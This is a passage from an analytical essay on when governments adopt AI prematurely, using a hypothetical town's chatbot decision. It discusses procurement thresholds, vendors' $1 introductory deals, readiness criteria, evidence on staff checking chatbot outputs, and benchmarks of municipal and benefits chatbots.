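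The first two days also raised a question about supervision. At launch, the chatbot said official assessments had not found enough fraud to change the outcome of the 2020 election, which contradicted Trump. A day later, asked the same question, it said it didn't comment on past elections. It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and the chatbot continued to correct Trump's claim about record inflation. The White House said it would keep updating the site to give the most accurate information.

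An agency should be able to correct a public chatbot within a day. But if somebody did intervene here, they removed an answer that matched federal records. Evidence and an off switch are therefore not enough. The people who control a chatbot also need to want it to be right, and the reputation of a president who has publicly called it "damn good" depends on what it says.

### Britain, and the view from abroad

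Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 combines the same two kinds of reason: AI can improve public services and productivity, and Britain should make AI rather than only buy it from others. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the plan for the government, which agreed to take forward all fifty recommendations. The plan proposes that public bodies scan for opportunities, run pilots and then scale up what works. Tarrow would have done well to follow that sequence, provided a failed pilot really could end the project.

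Governments can treat one another's national plans as evidence for their own. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* (2026), a slide deck on the website of a Fujian provincial department, cites the British plan, a French plan and M-25-21 as signs of a global wave of government reform. CAICT has counted 18 countries or regions that use large models in government. An official in Fujian could reasonably conclude that many governments think AI is useful. But these plans are not results from working systems, and if the British, French and American governments were partly responding to one another, their plans are also weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be, as in a cascade.

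### Do governments count tools instead of results?

The United States federal inventory listed 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. In *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) take this growth as a sign of what the government values, and object that many of the uses detect fraud or select people for audit instead of helping people get services.

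The total is a poor measure of progress. At the tax agency alone, auditors found 126 active uses, including models that choose which returns to audit and tools that rewrite decades-old code. Each counts as one use, although a mistake in choosing audits could put an innocent family under investigation. The total can also rise when agencies start listing tools they already had or split one system into several entries.

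But agencies don't necessarily treat the count as a target. The inventory began under a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI, and it lets the public see which systems exist. Without it, Sidhu and Merluzzi would have had much more trouble showing that so many of the systems are used to detect fraud. The charge that agencies are chasing a higher count would be stronger if they got money or praise for longer lists, or if officials added tools shortly before the reporting date. Growth in the total doesn't show that either happened.

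Results are also hard to measure. Sidhu and Merluzzi offer Wisconsin as a better example. The state department that licenses nurses, contractors and cosmetologists used AI to cut waiting times. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, which meant an estimated $54 million in extra wages for people who could start work sooner. The number of licences is a far better measure than the number of tools, but it also depends on how many people apply and how many staff process the applications. To credit AI with the increase, the department would need to compare similar licences that it processed with and without AI.

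Governments can set targets for an AI system's results before buying it. The Shenzhen government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, a list of proposed AI uses for the city, includes an assistant for people dealing with government offices. The assistant should answer more than 90% of questions correctly and earn favourable ratings from more than 90% of users. These targets leave out people who gave up before rating it, and they would be more useful if compared with the same figures for the phone line.

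### When a target helps

Officials who defend adoption targets can reply that without them many agencies would do nothing, even where AI would help. An official who proposes a new tool takes the blame if it fails, whereas an unnecessary queue mainly affects the residents who wait in it, and newspapers rarely cover one that has existed for ten years. An order from above makes it safe to try a new tool. If Tarrow's head of customer service can say that the region required a pilot, she is no longer personally to blame for a failed chatbot.

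Some evidence suggests that this kind of support matters. Makridis reports Gallup surveys in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. In late 2025, 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 17% in mid-2023. Where managers supported AI, 65% used it frequently, compared with 37% where they didn't. These two figures must come from a narrower group of employees, since only 21% of the whole public-sector workforce used AI that often. Managers may also have become supportive after seeing their staff use AI successfully. Part of the rise in AI use came before M-25-21, so the memorandum can't explain all of it.

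Makridis blames the slow start partly on rules that put risk management ahead of experimentation, and on a lack of clear direction. He also notes that many employees who have access to AI don't use it because they can't see how it applies to their work. Some of them are probably missing a use that a good manager could show them, but others may be right that it doesn't apply. A target for the number of users doesn't distinguish between the two groups, so those who were right will open the tool once a month to satisfy their manager.

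Targets are therefore easiest to defend when they require governments to try something and report what happened. A region could require every city to test one promising use of AI against its current method, publish the figures and then decide whether to adopt it. A city that refused and gave its reasons would have fully complied. Tarrow could meet that target by showing that two more people on the phones did better than the chatbot. Reluctant cities could still run a careless test and refuse, so someone would have to spend time reading the reports instead of just counting them.

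## How vendors, consultants and buying rules shape adoption

Tarrow would almost certainly have to buy a chatbot before it could test one against putting two more people on the phones. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Employees of smaller cities were more likely to feel overwhelmed, and only three interviewees worked in cities of under 200,000 people, so Tarrow would probably find buying AI harder than most interviewees did.

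### From idea to renewal

In a full competition, a city publishes a request for proposals, scores the vendors' replies and negotiates a contract. In some places the council must approve the contract. The table shows such a purchase in Tarrow through to renewal. Most of the third column comes from the interviews.

| Stage | What would show need | What can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Call figures from before any vendor's visit | A sales demonstration that supplies both the problem and the product |
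| Request for proposals | A description of the problem that more phone staff could also solve | A price below the review threshold, a donation, or use of another government's contract |
| Scoring | Results on questions that Tarrow's residents really ask | Marks for the vendor's team and project plan |
| Contract | A target for correct answers, and a right to leave | The vendor's standard terms |
| Use | Error counts and waiting times | A vendor that supplies no results after launch |
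| Renewal | A comparison with the original problem | Staff who have got used to the tool |

The request for proposals is the last good opportunity to ask whether Tarrow needs a chatbot at all. If the request specifies a chatbot, the scoring can at most identify the best one offered. In one of the cities, ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan, then chose three vendors to give live demonstrations. Staff can compare vendors carefully this way without ever considering putting two more people on the phones instead.

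Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall, so they committed before they could gather the most useful evidence. They often didn't renegotiate afterwards. After a system had caused harm, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that the contract entitled it to five support calls.

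### Cheap tools and the review threshold

Many purchases never go through a competitive process. City employees can usually spend up to a set amount with a government purchasing card without asking the procurement department. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that these limits are meant to focus attention on the riskiest projects, with price as the measure of risk.

The price of an AI tool is a poor measure of its risk. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". Cities can also adopt another government's contract, a practice called piggybacking, often without negotiating their own terms.

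Cities sometimes acquire AI without deciding to, whether or not they fear falling behind. Vendors added AI features to software that cities already used, and six interviewees described struggling to switch these features off. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but a city can't give up its email software as easily.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI through these other routes. That is plausible, but they didn't count purchases, and interviewees who oversee AI may be especially likely to remember purchases that bypassed their review.

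### What vendors tell cities

Vendors often left out basic information unless someone asked for it. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give wrong answers, the most obvious risk for a service like Tarrow's.

Cities that asked vendors about their AI products didn't always get useful answers. Vendors cited intellectual property when they refused to complete disclosure forms, and some wouldn't report accuracy separately for different groups of residents. Cities that did get figures had trouble interpreting them. A privacy manager said her department asked for one standard measure of a model's accuracy but didn't know what value would be good enough. Vendors also tested their products on their own data, so results from different vendors weren't comparable.

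Some cities pay consultants to make up for this lack of expertise. In the Canadian survey, consultants' influence was associated with every kind of pressure to adopt, so a city that hires them for neutral advice may also come under more pressure.

A city's leverage over vendors depended partly on whether its reviewers could block a purchase. One IT director's city required an AI review before purchase, so she turned down a vendor that called basic performance information proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the cities' standards.

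The interviews cover only the buyers' side. A company that builds its chatbot on another firm's model may not know what data went into that model. Some vendors were helpful. One was open about the limits of its drones, so the city avoided using them where they were inaccurate.

Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that even a customer as large as the US federal government fails to secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys AI through ordinary commercial routes.

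### AI for a dollar

The federal government has nevertheless obtained very low prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, negotiates directly with technology companies through its OneGov programme. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide a year of ChatGPT for $1, according to Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). Anthropic and Google made similar offers that month, and xAI later offered its Grok models for $0.42 per agency.

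| Company | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | From 1 October 2026, 50% off usage charges for 27 months |
| Anthropic | $1, per user according to later reports | Extended to 31 October 2026, then replaced by 40% off usage charges |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. That figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they use the tools, and a GSA official later told FedScoop that some offers "may not have taken flight so much". GSA credits the AI deals with savings of about $1.4 billion but doesn't explain the calculation in its announcement. If GSA counted the discount on every account, the total includes accounts that agencies would never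 have bought at full price.

Agencies used to pay a dollar, but the new discounts are taken off the list price. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If an agency's 2,000 employees each use $15 worth of tokens a month at list price, the agency pays $180,000 a year after a 50% discount. If employees start giving the model longer tasks that use five times as many tokens, the annual bill would rise to $900,000.

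Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that two analyst firms warned that such bills are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. But neither new deal has a minimum purchase, so an agency pays nothing if it stops using the tool. The bill also gives managers a reason to ask whether the tool is worth its price, which they didn't have when the fee was $1.

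The end of Anthropic's offer has already affected one large purchase. The Department of Health and Human Services introduced Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department announced plans to keep Claude through a contract awarded without open competition. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising. Tillipman told Alder that these are fairly general chatbot services and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence.

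The department describes the contract as a stopgap and plans to hold a competition later. It can evidently change supplier when ordered to, though doing so may be expensive. Earlier in 2026, its Food and Drug Administration began moving an internal chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across government.

### An earlier free offer

In April 2026, ProPublica compared the $1 deals with a free security upgrade that Microsoft had given federal agencies. After foreign hackers broke into government systems, the White House asked technology companies for help. In 2021 Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered its most advanced security tools free for up to a year. The G5 licence, which included these tools, normally cost nearly 60% more than the one many federal employees had.

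Microsoft's consultants worked inside the agencies, installing the tools and training staff. According to former salespeople in ProPublica's original investigation, the company expected that agencies would then find it too costly and disruptive to leave. The Defense Department had resisted the upgrade for years because of its price, but it began paying once the free period ended, as did many civilian agencies.

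Microsoft says that its only goal was to meet an urgent government request, and that agencies were free to use other vendors. Renewal alone doesn't show that agencies were trapped, since satisfied agencies also renew. The evidence of intent comes largely from eight former employees, most of them anonymous. Still, a Microsoft vice president requested a forecast of which customers would be paying by the end of the offer, which fits their account.

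The upgrade also responded to a documented problem, the theft of government data by hackers. An agency can need a tool and still become too dependent on its supplier. But some agencies already had similar tools from other companies, and Microsoft's salespeople advised them to drop those as redundant.

### Do vendors exploit fear, create it or just lower the price?

Microsoft's experience suggests that a low price isn't always enough. Earlier in 2021 it had offered a different security tool free for a year, and fewer agencies took it up than the company wanted. The later offer added consultants and the backing of the White House. Because several things changed at once, it's unclear which made the difference. The salespeople benefited from an existing fear of another attack rather than a fear of falling behind.

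The $1 deals also drew on an existing rivalry. GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic's offer would help make the United States the global leader in government AI adoption. Tech Policy Press's *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* objects that talk of a race makes speed the goal. Here the buyer, GSA, also talked about a race, so vendors can't be the only source of the pressure.

A low price makes fear harder to detect. Suppose Tarrow's officials expect a chatbot to save $20,000 a year, and would pay another $10,000 to stop the awkward questions about Belling. They wouldn't buy it at $60,000. At $25,000 they would buy it only because of the questions, and at $1 they would buy it anyway. Even if they expected no savings, slight embarrassment or curiosity would be enough to make them buy it at $1. So the number of agencies that accepted a $1 offer is very weak evidence of how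 many were afraid.

With a few additions, an experiment that tells only some towns about other adopters could also separate these three explanations. The news would come in a vendor's sales letter, and a separate random draw would give half the towns a large discount. Officials would rate how worried they were about falling behind, both before and after the experiment.

If only price matters, the discount should increase purchases and the letter should have no effect. If vendors exploit existing fear, the letter should increase purchases mainly in towns where officials were already worried. If vendors create the fear, officials who had been calm should become worried after reading the letter, and then buy.

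### The case for cheap trials

GSA defends the deals mainly by saying that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long purchasing process. The deals do address a real problem, since the cities Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign before they could test. OpenAI also argues that the programme helped agencies understand how its tools could support their staff. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected records from the trial period to make later prices more transparent.

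These are good reasons for a trial, but an agency learns much more from one if it keeps a comparison group. A department that gives Claude to everyone at once can count logins and ask staff whether they like the tool, but it can't easily tell whether letters go out sooner, because it has no similar staff working without it. Giving the tool to half the offices for three months would cost no more and would show whether they do.

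A nearly free trial can also discourage competitors. Bell reports in *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* that Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform to government, filed a formal protest in August 2025. If smaller suppliers can't match a $1 price, agencies may have fewer alternatives when the trial ends.

### Safeguards for buyers

The most direct way to fix the threshold problem is to review AI tools regardless of price. Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from their procurement process. One of them ran the review through its existing online purchasing system and was fairly confident that it would catch any AI. But if reviews are slow, staff may not wait for them. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved. For most free products, a quick check of what information the tool will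 receive may be enough.

Standard disclosures help cities that don't know what to ask. The GovAI Coalition, a network founded to give local governments a voice in AI, publishes a FactSheet on which vendors report what data they trained a system on, how they tested it and how well it performed. Its Vendor Agreement adds contract terms, including some that require vendors to fix AI incidents and let the government monitor performance. Most of the cities planned to use only the parts they considered most important. If enough cities insist on the same questions, vendors should find it harder to refuse, but these documents don't apply to purchases made without negotiation. They also describe only the product, so they can't show that Tarrow needs it.

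A staged contract could require that evidence. Tarrow would pay for a small trial and expand it only if the chatbot met a target set in advance, such as answering 95% of 500 real permit questions correctly and shortening the phone queue more than extra staff would. The chatbot has to meet the target before each expansion, because M-25-21 can exempt small pilots from its minimum practices and those pilots can later grow.

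Even a chatbot that passes may later run on a different model. A GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 addresses this. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause gives buyers notice of a model change, access to the replacement and a chance to test it. GSA issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking and included some changes that industry had requested (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*; Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

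Exit terms should fix the price after the trial, let the agency take its data with it and end access unless the agency decides to renew. The first OneGov deals differed on renewal. OpenAI's subscriptions didn't renew automatically, while according to a distributor's page for Gemini, customers "must renew at a per user price". Tillipman argues that agencies should secure exit terms during the promotional period, because they will have less leverage later. A contract can't undo staff's reliance on a tool, so an agency that wants to be able to leave should also keep some staff practised in another way of working.

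No one seems to have evaluated any of these safeguards by comparing purchases made with and without it. The interviews show how reviews and disclosures worked in a few cities, but not whether they led to better purchases, and the GSA clause is only weeks old.

Researchers could use cost thresholds to study the effect of reviewing AI purchases. If a city reviews purchases of 25,000 or more, they could compare tools that cost slightly less than that with tools that cost slightly more, and check two years later which ones staff still used and which had caused complaints. The two groups should otherwise be similar, unless vendors or officials set prices to avoid the review. A cluster of contracts at 24,900 would suggest that they had, which would make the comparison unreliable but would be useful for the city to know.

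## When adoption is premature

Reviewing every AI purchase, whatever its price, only helps if the reviewers have a standard to judge it by. The two parts of the definition of premature adoption, evidence and capacity, give them five things to ask for before deployment:

1. A stated problem, specific enough that something other than AI could also solve it.
2. A baseline, meaning how long the task takes now, what it costs and how often staff get it wrong.
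3. A trial on the agency's own cases, compared with the same work done without the tool.
4. Staff who can tell when an output is wrong and have time to look.
5. A way to stop, which needs a named person, a trigger set in advance and another way of doing the work.

Saying that a tool "works" means little without specifying the problem and the baseline, so both belong here even though they may look like tests of need, which is a separate matter. Tarrow has probably never counted how often its phone staff get permit questions wrong, and without that number it can't say whether a chatbot answers them well enough.

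### A drafting assistant and a benefits tool

How much evidence an agency needs depends on what happens when the tool is wrong.

| Requirement | Drafting assistant | Benefits decision tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Letters take staff too long | Claimants wait too long or get wrong decisions |
| Baseline | Minutes per letter, and how many letters managers send back | Waiting times, and how many decisions auditors find to be wrong |
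| Trial | Half a team uses it for a month | Staff handle the same past claims with and without it, and reviewers compare the results blind |
| Checking | The writer knows the subject and reads every line | Trained staff have the full file, and auditors also sample claims that nobody appealed |
| Stopping | Staff write their own letters again | Enough staff remain to decide claims by hand, and someone can trace and correct past errors |

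Amsterdam tested a chatbot as a drafting assistant by giving it to 150 civil servants for four weeks and analysing their prompts. According to Amsterdam Intelligence's *Generative AI Pilot* (2024), 38% of prompts were requests for facts, and only 58% of the responses were verifiably correct. That is a poor result for a source of facts, but it matters much less for rewriting a paragraph, because the writer can check the new version by reading it. The city has since introduced ChatAmsterdam, an assistant for which the Dutch Algorithm Register lists summarising and rewriting texts as example uses.

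Even a letter can contain facts that need checking. In Washington State, a mayor's assistant asked ChatGPT to write a letter for a grant application that included some facts about violence in Native communities. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that about half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched the chatbot's. Someone needed to look up those facts, because reading the letter wouldn't show whether they were true.

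Colorado's labour department took part in an unusually careful trial of a benefits tool, described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built the tool to suggest follow-up questions for workers and employers when an unemployment claim is unclear, but it doesn't decide the claim. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and reviewers compared the questionnaires without knowing which had been written with it.

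All eight adjudicators found the tool useful. Reviewers preferred its unedited questions to the ones the department had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the department's in 31%. A vendor could have sold the tool on these results. But using it saved adjudicators an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and reviewers showed no clear preference between questionnaires written with and without it.

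The comparison with the past was misleading because, even without AI, adjudicators in the trial beat the old questionnaires by 56% to 26%. They may have been more expert than their colleagues, had more time, or taken extra care because researchers were watching. The paper's claim that the model significantly outperformed the old questionnaires rests on 90 comparisons and a p-value of 0.1. The tool could still help in a crisis, when an agency has to bring in inexperienced staff. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and they wrote clearly better questionnaires with it, though two people is a very small sample.

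A tool that recommended granting or refusing claims would need a stricter trial that counted wrong refusals and wrong payments separately. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), which tested two commercial research tools on state unemployment law, shows why one accuracy figure isn't enough. Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI had similar accuracy scores, 0.58 and 0.64, but made different kinds of errors. Westlaw AI found 91% of what it should have found, but half of what it reported was wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29%, though it reported fewer wrong results.

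### When is it worth testing first?

Testing first isn't always the better choice, because it postpones the benefits of a good tool. Suppose a tool works with probability *p*. Over five years, Tarrow's residents gain 4 a year if it works and lose 6 a year if it fails. A one-year test subtracts 0.5 from the total and shows for certain whether the tool works.

If Tarrow deploys the tool at once and can't reverse the decision, residents gain 20 if it works and lose 30 if it fails. The expected value is 20*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 30. If Tarrow tests first, residents get four years of benefits from a good tool and none of the losses from a bad one, so testing is worth 16*p* − 0.5. Immediate deployment is better only when 34*p* is more than 29.5, or when *p* is above 0.87.

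If Tarrow can stop a failing tool after a year, it risks losing only 6. Deployment is then worth 20*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 26*p* − 6, and the threshold falls to 0.55.

| Chance that the tool works | Deploy, can't stop | Test first | Deploy, can stop after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −15 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 13.9 | 17.4 |

The right to stop is worth much less if nobody notices that the tool is failing. If Tarrow has only a 50% chance of noticing after a year, and otherwise keeps a bad tool for all five years, deployment is worth 38*p* − 18 and the threshold rises to 0.80. A city with an excellent exit clause but no error counts is in roughly this position.

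The size of the possible loss also matters. A bad drafting assistant might cause a loss of only 1 a year, so if the agency can stop using it, deploying it beats testing whenever *p* is above 0.10. A benefits tool that wrongly refuses people might cause a loss of 60 a year. Even if the agency could stop using it after a year, it should test first unless *p* is above 0.93.

*p* is the least reliable number in any such calculation, because the people proposing a tool usually believe in it. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail. Projects can fail for many reasons, so this isn't a direct estimate of 1 − *p*. But if *p* were 0.2, testing would be worth 2.7, while deploying a stoppable tool would lose 0.8.

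Fear of falling behind adds a reward for launching this year, whether or not the tool works. When *p* is 0.4, testing is worth 5.9 to residents and deploying a stoppable tool is worth 4.4. If an early launch is worth another 2 to the mayor in good publicity, the mayor will prefer to deploy. Reputational pressure would then cause premature adoption, leaving residents 1.5 worse off on average.

### Evidence from chatbots in use

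For a city chatbot, the baseline should include the tools that residents already have on their phones. In *Benchmarking Municipal AI Chatbot Performance*, Rudzitis and Weißmüller (2025) put 26 prompts to every chatbot then in use by Dutch municipalities and to two general models. They varied details about the user, in 326 interactions overall. ChatGPT-4o scored 95.7% on a combined measure of competence and integrity, well above all the municipal systems. Some municipal chatbots failed basic standards of lawful and equal service. The researchers also found discriminatory replies to usernames that suggested a particular ethnicity.

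This suggests that some of the municipalities either weren't comparing their chatbots with the alternatives or weren't acting on the results. An unexpired contract or privacy concerns could explain why a city kept a weaker system, but neither explains unlawful advice. The benchmark doesn't prove that the municipalities launched their chatbots too early, since nothing as good as ChatGPT-4o may have existed at the time. It also left out the staff who answer the phones, so it can't show whether residents would be better off with no chatbot.

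Peart (2026) describes live chatbots in American cities that pointed a user who asked about police accountability to court address forms and answered a question about crime with 50 unfiltered search results. Testing them for an afternoon with real residents' questions would probably have exposed both problems.

Chatbots for staff are harder to judge because staff use them for so many things. *GovChat*, a 2026 study, collected 3,216 chat threads from 15 state and local jurisdictions in five states through public records requests. Staff used the chatbots for ordinary office work such as drafting emails, but about 20% of the threads were for policy analysis, 16% for contracting and 10% for public outreach. The chatbots got 19% of their legal citations wrong and sometimes misstated the law, and some officials left value judgements to them.

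The 19% is a share of citations, not of all answers, and it covers chats from 2023 to 2026, so the latest models may do better. It's also impossible to tell from the logs how many errors officials caught before acting. The range of uses is a bigger problem for the readiness test. After a sensible trial on emails, an agency might approve a chatbot for drafting, then find staff using it to interpret a contract. The agency has to approve particular uses and check the logs occasionally to see whether staff are keeping to them.

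Agencies can't substitute published benchmark scores for the trial. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. None met all its criteria for public-sector use, which include realistic tasks and measures of cost and fairness. Only one reported both cost and fairness.

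### Can staff check the outputs?

Many agencies rely on a "human in the loop", someone who reviews what the system produces. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such reviewers do, using 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Most of the caseworkers also saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers had set between 53% and 100%.

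Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with the best chatbots got 76%, a large improvement that agencies have good reason to take seriously. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, although that comparison included only four questions. Caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement with it didn't vary significantly with how good it was. As a result, they accepted many wrong answers and rejected many right ones.

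The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, and a caseworker with a manual and some time would presumably catch more errors. In Colorado, the adjudicators had the claim in front of them and specialised in one programme. They edited 78% of the tool's drafts, and reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions. So people can be good checkers, but an agency shouldn't assume its own staff are. It could find out by adding known errors to the trial and counting how many they catch.

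Some agencies may not have the staff to do even that. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas said agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where the agency has a strong risk framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, who spoke at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop.

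Rojas's proposal is a reasonable substitute for human review in some work. An agent that sorts security logs and can't change anything is unlikely to do much damage before someone notices. A benefits decision is different, because network monitoring can show which files a system opened but not whether it got a claimant's rent wrong. Rojas was talking about IT, not benefits, and M-25-21 requires that a human be able to intervene in high-impact systems. Even so, the statement describes how premature adoption can happen without any fear of falling behind. Staff cuts make an automated tool more attractive while removing the people who could supervise it.

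Another AI system could do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and asked it to find errors planted in legal briefs. It caught 84% of the errors but missed nearly half of the wrong page references. Judging from the published scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to review the warnings.

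### The harm from waiting

Slow agencies also hurt people, which complicates the case for caution. Magesh and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2017 injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for appeals over disability benefits, and that an estimated 7% died while waiting. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52%. They also cite a finding that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. An agency that rejects a tool for making mistakes should compare it with the delays and errors of existing services rather than with a perfect official.

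AI has already shortened some waits. The OECD reports that a system in Peru cut the time courts need to draft protection measures for victims of domestic violence from three hours to 40 seconds. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, another system reduced the number of buildings that American disaster officials had to review from over a million to 77,000. In Peru, a judge still has to read the draft before a victim is protected, but three hours of drafting is a long time for a court with many such cases.

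If the present service in the worked example were so bad that a good tool benefited residents by 20 a year instead of 4, deploying a stoppable tool would be better than a one-year test whenever *p* is above 0.21. When delay is this harmful, an agency with a fair chance of success and a working off switch should deploy the tool and measure the results as it goes.

It could also run a shorter test. With the original gains, a three-month test that was as reliable as the one-year test and cost the same would be worth 19*p* − 0.5. It would beat deploying a tool that takes a year to stop unless *p* was above 0.79. Will quotes a National Institutes of Health official who says AI has helped the institute reach the point of failure within days instead of months.

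Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) makes a detailed case that American agencies are being held back in adopting AI. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs advertised since 2016, just under 3% mention AI skills. The budget process starts a year and a half before the money arrives, so officials have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. A paperwork law requires agencies to get approval before surveying users, which can take six to nine months. Technologists told Brookings that pilots succeeded when a supervisor explicitly gave them room to experiment, and that White House orders often gave them cover. Without such support, even talented people may choose the conventional option.

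The OECD says governments often treat most AI projects as high-risk, whatever the project, which discourages officials from trying anything. Of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses of AI in European Commission data, 58% were still being planned, developed or piloted.

These accounts seriously weaken the claim that agencies everywhere are rushing. But a large share of projects at the pilot stage doesn't prove that agencies are too cautious, because some pilots should fail and stop. Some barriers are also more useful than others. A security review may prevent a disaster, while a six-month wait for permission to ask users what they think slows adoption and makes the evidence worse.

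### Too fast and too slow in the same agency

Brookings reports that, where agencies gave the information, nearly 60% of federal AI uses were in pilots or hadn't reached deployment. But it also reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. An agency may have tested a system without recording it in the inventory, so a gap there doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing. Still, with gaps this common, outsiders can't tell which systems are safe.

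A shortage of AI specialists could explain both figures. An agency with few specialists takes a long time to get a translation tool approved and has nobody to monitor a fraud model that a contractor has installed. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses whose origins agencies described. Hiring specialists might therefore improve both cases by speeding up adoption of the translation tool and slowing adoption of the fraud model.

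Uniform rules can do similar damage. If every tool needs the same 40-page form, staff with a modest idea give up, while a consultant fills in the form for a project the mayor backs. Fear of falling behind would make this worse, because it leads institutions to favour projects that outsiders can see. Tarrow might rush to launch its chatbot and spend years ignoring software that could sort housing repair requests by urgency, because no councillor has asked about it.

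Calling a whole agency too fast or too slow therefore makes little sense. Tarrow could be reckless with the chatbot and too cautious about the repairs in the same month, and a general instruction to speed up or slow down would correct one mistake and worsen the other.

### Old verdicts and new models

An assessment of a 2023 AI tool is a poor guide to what an agency can buy in late 2026. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or attached to the wrong case, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024. An agency that banned AI from legal drafting in 2023 had a good reason, but that reason was much weaker within a year.

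Models have also improved quickly on SNAP questions. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests whether models can help people with realistic problems, using standards that policy experts have checked. The best score rose from 68.1% in a study published in June to 76.9% in October. Vals AI considers this well short of what unsupervised use requires. That may be right, but the benchmark includes no score for human caseworkers, so it can't show whether a resident would get better help by waiting an hour on the phone for one.

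Newer models aren't always better at a particular task. GPT-5.1 fabricated or mismatched 6.57% of its citations, about five times the rate of the best GPT-4o version. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6% on the SNAP benchmark, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%. An agency whose vendor switches models therefore needs to repeat the trial, even if the new model is better overall.

Better models raise *p*, which strengthens the case for deploying sooner if the agency can stop, but they don't supply the other things on the list. Vals AI found that models struggled with questions that depended on a local office's procedures, such as how to reschedule a missed interview, because nobody had published those procedures in a usable form. Recent rule changes also caused errors. If Tarrow's permit page shows last year's fee, a better model may still quote that fee, and do so more convincingly.

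How an agency sets up a tool can matter more than which model it chooses. The models in the June study scored an average of 28.2% when they had to answer immediately from memory, and 58.4% when they could search the web and ask follow-up questions. Most of the gain came from the questions. An agency that buys the best model but offers it only through a single search box could easily do worse than one that lets a cheaper model ask about the household first.

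Better models may make checking harder. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and that those cases are less well known, so each document takes longer to verify. Staff who see one mistake in a hundred answers will probably also read less carefully than staff who see one in five.

A careful test is still useful after its result is out of date. If Tarrow had tested a chatbot on 500 real permit questions in 2023 and rejected it, the staff could keep the questions, update the answers when fees change, and test each new model in an afternoon.

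## What cancelled and withdrawn systems show

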